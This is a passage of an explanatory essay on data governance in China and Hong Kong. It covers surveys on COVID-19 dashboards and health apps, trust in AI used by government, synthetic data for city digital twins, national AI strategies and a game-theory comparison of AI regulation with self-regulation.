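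The paper probably confuses the law with an earlier text. It cites two works from 2019 to describe a law passed in 2021, and China Daily mentions a separate data security regulation that the cyberspace regulator issued in 2019.

Their comparison with Europe still holds after the correction, but less strongly. Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million, while Amazon was fined $886.6 million under the European Union's data protection regulation. The correct text also strengthens Yarime's concern about the government. The law requires state bodies to collect only the data they need for their duties and to keep personal information confidential. But while a company that neglects security may lose its licence, the chapter on penalties sets no fine for a state body that does the same, and the officials responsible face unspecified sanctions.

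A second national law, on personal information, took effect in November 2021 and also applies to government agencies. It allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only for public security, and requires individual consent for any other use of the images. Public security is a broad purpose, so how much the law restricts surveillance depends on who decides what that purpose covers.

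### What had changed by 2026

China has since adopted a national rule similar to Shenzhen's 2015 rule. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on government data sharing that took effect on 1 August 2025. According to Xinhua's (2025) summary, a department may not collect data again if it can do its job with shared data, and may not invent conditions that obstruct sharing. Existing platforms must join one national system, and governments should in principle not build new platforms for exchanging data. As a result, the woman from Hunan will probably be asked the same questions less often, though more agencies may be able to see her answers.

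The regulations also deal with some of the problems reported from Shenzhen. They set time limits for answering requests and procedures for correcting errors and settling disputes. Higher-level departments must return data to lower-level ones that need it for their work, which could ease the loss of control that Große-Bley and Kostka described.

Whether departments will comply is less certain. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) still described data locked away in departments as a massive problem, four years after the Data Security Law called for a unified government data platform. China Policy's *government data sharing administrative regulations* adds that many businesses do not know what public data exists or how to get it.

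The rules for companies have become more detailed. Holders of "important" data must assess their security risks every year and report to a regulator within 20 working days of finishing, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. In October 2025 the legislature amended the older Cybersecurity Law, adding provisions on state support for AI, both to improve cybersecurity and to make AI more secure, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025).

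Governments have also begun to license public data to chosen operators, who can turn it into products. Longhua, a district of Shenzhen, has drafted such a scheme, citing the city's 2021 regulation among its legal grounds. In *公共数据资源授权运营的模式选择、权益平衡与风险治理*, Chen, Zhou and Dong (2026) see unresolved conflicts between public benefit and profit, and between broad access and monopoly. Licensing may give operators a reason to clean the data, which Shenzhen's information centre could not do fast enough. But an operator with exclusive access could charge other firms high prices for the data.

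The pricing and ownership of data remain unsettled. In April 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidelines for registering data property, following trials in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026) explains that a registration certificate would create no new enforcement right, but might let a company list data as an asset or borrow against it. Shenzhen's registration rules lapsed on 1 July 2026, after three years, according to Digital Policy Alert.

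The grids also have new uses. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2026年优化市场化营商环境工作方案*, a plan for improving the city's business climate, has community grid offices help assign address codes to businesses inside libraries, parks and railway stations, so that they can get licences more easily.

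## Personal data, public trust and AI

Yarime and Veronica Li have twice surveyed Hong Kong residents about their views on data collection. Li was a master's student at HKUST during the first survey and later a doctoral student at University College London.

### Hong Kong's COVID-19 dashboards

Li and Yarime carried out the first survey in 2021. It concerned COVID-19 dashboards, which were frequently updated web pages that mapped cases. Trust in the Hong Kong government was very low at the time after the 2019 protests, and this had already held back contact tracing and vaccination. *Strengthening Community Resilience via Data Governance* (Li and Yarime, 2022) summarises the study.

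Three dashboards by local developers served the general public. The government's Centre for Health Protection ran the official one with the Smart City Consortium, volunteers ran COVID-19 in HK, and an app developer called thebaselab ran a global one. The two that covered Hong Kong in detail showed the building where each patient lived, the places the patient had visited, and demographic details such as age and sex. The city also released the seat numbers of infected passengers on public transport. One user told the researchers that an entry contained enough detail to identify the patient, which would be easier in a small village than in a tower block with hundreds of flats.

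Li and Yarime received 804 valid survey responses, 367 of them from people who used the dashboards. They also interviewed 11 users and the developers of all three sites. About 74 percent of users consulted a dashboard to avoid crowded or high-risk places, and 48 percent wanted to know where patients lived. Asked about their own data, about 59 percent would share health data with a dashboard and 41 percent their location, but only 32 percent would give their name and 7 percent an identity number.

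Li and Yarime see a free-rider problem here, because people benefit from other patients' disclosures but prefer to withhold their own. They say about two-thirds of respondents were interested in residential and location data. The gap between wanting others' data and sharing one's own looks smaller if we compare the 48 percent who wanted patients' addresses with the 41 percent who would share their own location.

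People may also trust a government's figures without trusting it with their personal data. Many interviewees believed the official case numbers, though some of them distrusted the government in other matters. Yet about 80 percent of users were hesitant to give personal data to either the official dashboard or the volunteers' one. Among the 144 users who did not want the government to collect their data, half were slightly or not at all willing to give it to the official site. A third were that reluctant to give it to the volunteers' site, so changing the recipient made only some of them more willing.

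Other cities found ways to publish useful data with less risk to patients. Seoul left out age and occupation. Tokyo gave each patient's age, sex and occupation, but said only whether the person lived in Tokyo. It reported the number of cases in each municipality separately. Totals can also cause harm. A dashboard in Singapore showed that most patients were male and most were Bangladeshi. Many were migrant workers living in dormitories too crowded for social distancing, but the figures on their own could make these groups look careless.

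Survey respondents thought that deleting data after a fixed period would do most to ease their concerns. Li and Yarime also recommend that governments explain why they collect data, ask for consent again when the terms change, and use public feedback to revise the design. Hong Kong's experience supports the last point. The health centre first published its case data as PDFs, which outside developers struggled to turn into maps, and later released the data in a format that software could read.

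The study is less convincing on its larger claim, that openness about cases built trust in the health authority. A single survey cannot show whether trust rose, and people who distrusted the official numbers may have avoided the dashboards. The survey also under-represented people aged 55 or over by about 15 percent, although older people were most at risk from the disease.

### Who would use a health app

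Li, Yarime and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural perspectives on personal health data sharing and app design*, asked a similar question outside an emergency. In November 2023 they showed adults in Hong Kong and London a mock-up of an app that would use personal data to give health advice. About half saw a version for COVID-19 and the rest saw one for general respiratory health, but this difference did not affect the results. Participants read a short privacy policy, rated their agreement with a series of statements, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use the app.

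The survey drew 2,774 responses. After removing duplicates, incomplete responses and those finished in under two minutes, the researchers had 2,362. They also excluded 40 people who had chosen "other/prefer not to say" for gender and education, which left 1,308 respondents from Hong Kong and 1,014 from London.

The questions followed the COM-B model, which explains behaviour by a person's capability, opportunity and motivation. For example, someone may want health advice but not understand the settings, or may understand them but distrust the company. Li and colleagues used regression to estimate how each answer related to willingness, with the other answers held constant.

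| Part of the model | What the survey asked about | Relation to willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological capability | Understanding how the app uses data | Positive in both cities |
| Psychological capability | Understanding the privacy risks | Not significant in either city |
| Physical opportunity | Control over how the app uses data | Positive in London, not significant in Hong Kong |
| Social opportunity | A request from a healthcare provider or government agency | Not significant in either city |
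| Automatic motivation | Comfort with sharing location data | Positive in Hong Kong, not significant in London |
| Reflective motivation | Trust in advice from a medical expert or from AI | Positive in both cities, and stronger for the expert |

Most of these effects are small. A person who scored one point higher on understanding how the app used data was about 0.07 to 0.09 points more willing to use it. Worry about respiratory infections added about 0.09 to 0.11. Trust in a medical expert's advice had the largest consistent effect, two to three times that of trust in AI advice. Opinions of AI advice were lukewarm, and about 80 percent of answers in each city fell in the middle three of the five options.

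Living in London rather than Hong Kong added 0.39 points. About 60 percent of Hong Kong respondents would not share data with an app if a government health agency had developed it or could see the data, while about 60 percent of Londoners would. More than 40 percent in Hong Kong felt strong discomfort about sharing their location, compared with under 10 percent in London. In their written comments, some Hong Kong respondents mentioned surveillance and weak penalties for leaks. In the combined sample, women were less willing than men, and people with a university degree were less willing than those without one.

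The difference between the cities may partly reflect how the researchers found their respondents. In Hong Kong, a polling institute emailed its own panel, while in London, a survey company recruited people through a website that pays its users. People who complete online tasks for money may be more relaxed about giving data to an app. The analysis adjusts for age, gender and education, but it cannot separate the effect of the city from the effect of the recruitment method.

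*Apps are making personalised health advice possible*, a Cambridge University Press summary for general readers, concludes that people would share more data if they had more control over it. The separate results for Hong Kong give this less support. Control had no significant effect there, but trust in the government health agencies and public research institutions with access to the data did have one. A resident who fears surveillance has little reason to believe that a privacy setting will bind the government. An independent audit or a penalty for misuse might reassure them more, although the survey tested neither.

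The study mainly asked people whether they would use a hypothetical app, which is not the same as asking whether they would share health data, and nobody in the study shared any. People who say they would refuse may still accept when they are ill and want an answer quickly, and enthusiastic people may never install the app. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers could change with a real app. To measure the difference, researchers would have to offer a working app, vary who runs it and what it requests, and record which permissions people grant and later withdraw.

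### When people cannot refuse

In a chapter on trustworthy AI in the public sector, Naomi Aoki, Melvin Tay and Yarime start from the difference between services people can decline, such as a health app, and government actions they cannot, such as a tax audit of a case selected by an AI system. According to the abstract in University of Tokyo's *Prof. Naomi Aoki, PhD student Melvin Tay and Prof. Masaru Yarime contributed* (2024), governments have a special need for trustworthy AI for two reasons. First, much of what they do is coercive and affects society broadly. Second, when an AI system exercises discretion that the law gave to an official, that use of power needs democratic legitimacy.

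The second reason applies even to an accurate system. Suppose software ranks families for visits by child protection workers and finds more cases of neglect than the workers did by themselves. However accurate the predictions are, a parent may still ask who decided to count a missed medical appointment against a family, and whether voters can remove anyone responsible for that decision.

Aoki, Tay and Yarime systematically reviewed the existing research and found very little relevant empirical work, so they offer propositions for others to test. HKUST PPOL's *Fall 2024* (2024), which summarises the chapter, says that at least 49 countries were adopting AI in public services. It recommends transparent communication, involving the people affected, and clear frameworks for accountability. These suggestions are sensible, but the review found too little evidence to show that they increase trust.

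Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 and found that acceptance of AI depends on the sector as well as on the technology's design and performance. An earlier survey by Aoki fits this pattern. It found that Japanese residents trusted AI more for waste collection than for parental support, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Mistakes in waste collection are easier to correct, and the system needs less information about the household.

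The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people are sceptical of government AI. In its 2025 survey, the OECD asked how likely government agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, including lower costs and the protection of personal information. Such surveys measure trust in the agencies, which a good publicity campaign could raise without making any system safer.

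### Staging journeys to create data

Using less data about real people is one way to reduce the need for trust. Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones and can replace them where the real data are missing or too sensitive to share. In *Exploring city digital twins as policy tools*, Papyshev and Yarime (2021) consider using synthetic data for digital twins, computer models of a city that officials can use to test a change before making it. Their main example is Virtual Singapore, one of the most advanced of these models.

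A digital twin of streets and buildings needs data on how people move in order to predict the effects of a transport policy. Phone records could supply some of this data but would reveal where individuals live and work. The records also describe the city as it is, so they may not help much in predicting how people would respond to something new.

Papyshev and Yarime propose a "task-based" approach. According to The Living Library's summary of their article, a city sets up a service through which it asks people to carry out particular activities in an urban environment, to create data for a policy that lacks useful historical data. A related paper, *Exploring Digital Twins as Policy Tools*, adds that such behavioural data would let cities model a wider range of policies.

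Suppose a city is considering closing a bridge to cars. It would first work out which data it lacks, such as how people would reach a clinic on the other side. It would then recruit 200 volunteers, give each a starting point and an appointment time, and ask them to make the journey as if the bridge were closed. The service would record their routes and travel times. If 120 chose the tram and 80 the bus, analysts could put those choices into the digital twin and see whether the trams became overcrowded.

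These records come from real people and are synthetic only because the journeys are staged. Papyshev and Yarime argue that the approach avoids privacy concerns because the data do not represent any real individual in society. It protects people who do not take part, and volunteers need not reveal their homes or habits. But a recorded route can show that a particular volunteer walks slowly or avoids stairs, so the city would have to protect the volunteers' records too.

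Staged journeys also leave out things the city needs to know. The volunteers travel because someone asked them to, so the city cannot learn from their routes how many residents go to the clinic on a normal day, or how many would miss their appointments if the journey took 20 minutes longer. A volunteer has no child to collect from school on the way and may be fitter than the average patient. Staging journeys therefore reduces how much personal data a city must collect, but the bus company would still need to share real passenger counts so that the city could scale up the results and check the predictions.

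### Data in national AI strategies

Companies and researchers who develop AI also need data, and governments can supply it and restrict its use. Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, examined 31 national AI strategies to see what roles governments planned to take. They read and coded the texts, then used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document each group accounts for.

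The study identified 13 functions of the state. HKUST PPOL's *Newsletter Spring 2023* (2023) lists data among them, along with research, digital infrastructure, ethics, regulation and national security. The study grouped the 13 into three broad roles, which it called development, control and promotion. All three appear in every strategy, but in different proportions. East Asian and post-Soviet countries gave most weight to development, in which the state takes an active part in innovation. European Union members emphasised control, while the United States, Britain and Ireland preferred to promote AI and let private companies lead.

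These roles can conflict in a government's data policy. A health ministry may want to open hospital records to help AI developers, while a regulator may want to keep them closed to protect patients. A government can promise both in its strategy without saying which comes first. The study analyses what governments wrote, so it can't show how much data they later released. The strategies also predate the spread of generative AI, which has greatly increased demand for text, images and other training data.

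### Strict rules or self-regulation

*Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence* (2024), by Keith Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, compares command-and-control regulation, in which the state sets binding rules, with self-regulation, in which companies set their own. The paper, a publication of HKUST's *AI Ethics and Governance Lab*, uses game theory, which analyses how each party acts when the outcome also depends on what the others do. In such a model, the government has a definite aim and chooses the approach that serves it best.

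They find that minimal regulation makes sense only if the government puts something else ahead of consumers' actual welfare, such as innovation, domestic producers' profits, or the benefit consumers believe they are getting. Invented figures for an AI health app show why the aim matters. Users expect to gain more from the app under self-regulation, but they don't notice $45 million of harm from bad advice and leaked data. Strict rules cut the harm to $5 million, at some cost to the company.

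| What the government wants to maximise (invented figures) | Self-regulation | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| New products | 10 | 6 |
| Company's profit ($ million) | 50 | 30 |
| Gain that users expect ($ million) | 60 | 45 |
| Gain that users actually get ($ million) | 15 | 40 |

Self-regulation does better on the first three measures and strict rules do better on the last. If the company is foreign, the government may count only the users' gain, which is $25 million higher under strict rules, and so prefer them. If the company is domestic, the government may also count the company's profit, which reduces the advantage of strict rules to $5 million. If the unnoticed harm under self-regulation had been $35 million, self-regulation would have been better by $5 million on that combined measure.

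This sensitivity limits what a government can learn from such a model. It can show which approach suits which aim, but someone still has to find out how much harm AI products do. Users may be unable to say. In the health-app survey, people's confidence that they understood the privacy risks had no significant relation to their willingness to use the app. Real governments also combine the two approaches, or test products in regulatory sandboxes first.

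The model also concerns companies and consumers, so it fits public services less well. When a city uses AI to allocate housing, applicants cannot switch to another provider, and the government may break rules it wrote itself. China's Data Security Law, for example, sets fines for companies but none for state bodies.

Japan now leans towards promoting AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the country's approach as permissive compared with the European Union's AI Act, which sets detailed limits and obligations for providers. The main Japanese policies are a law to promote the development and use of AI and the AI Basic Plan of 2025, which states that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind" and calls for using AI to address social problems. Developers who want to train AI on patients' records must also comply with Japan's separate law on personal information. As with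 the services planned for the Super Cities, the government can encourage such a project, but patients may still have to agree to it.
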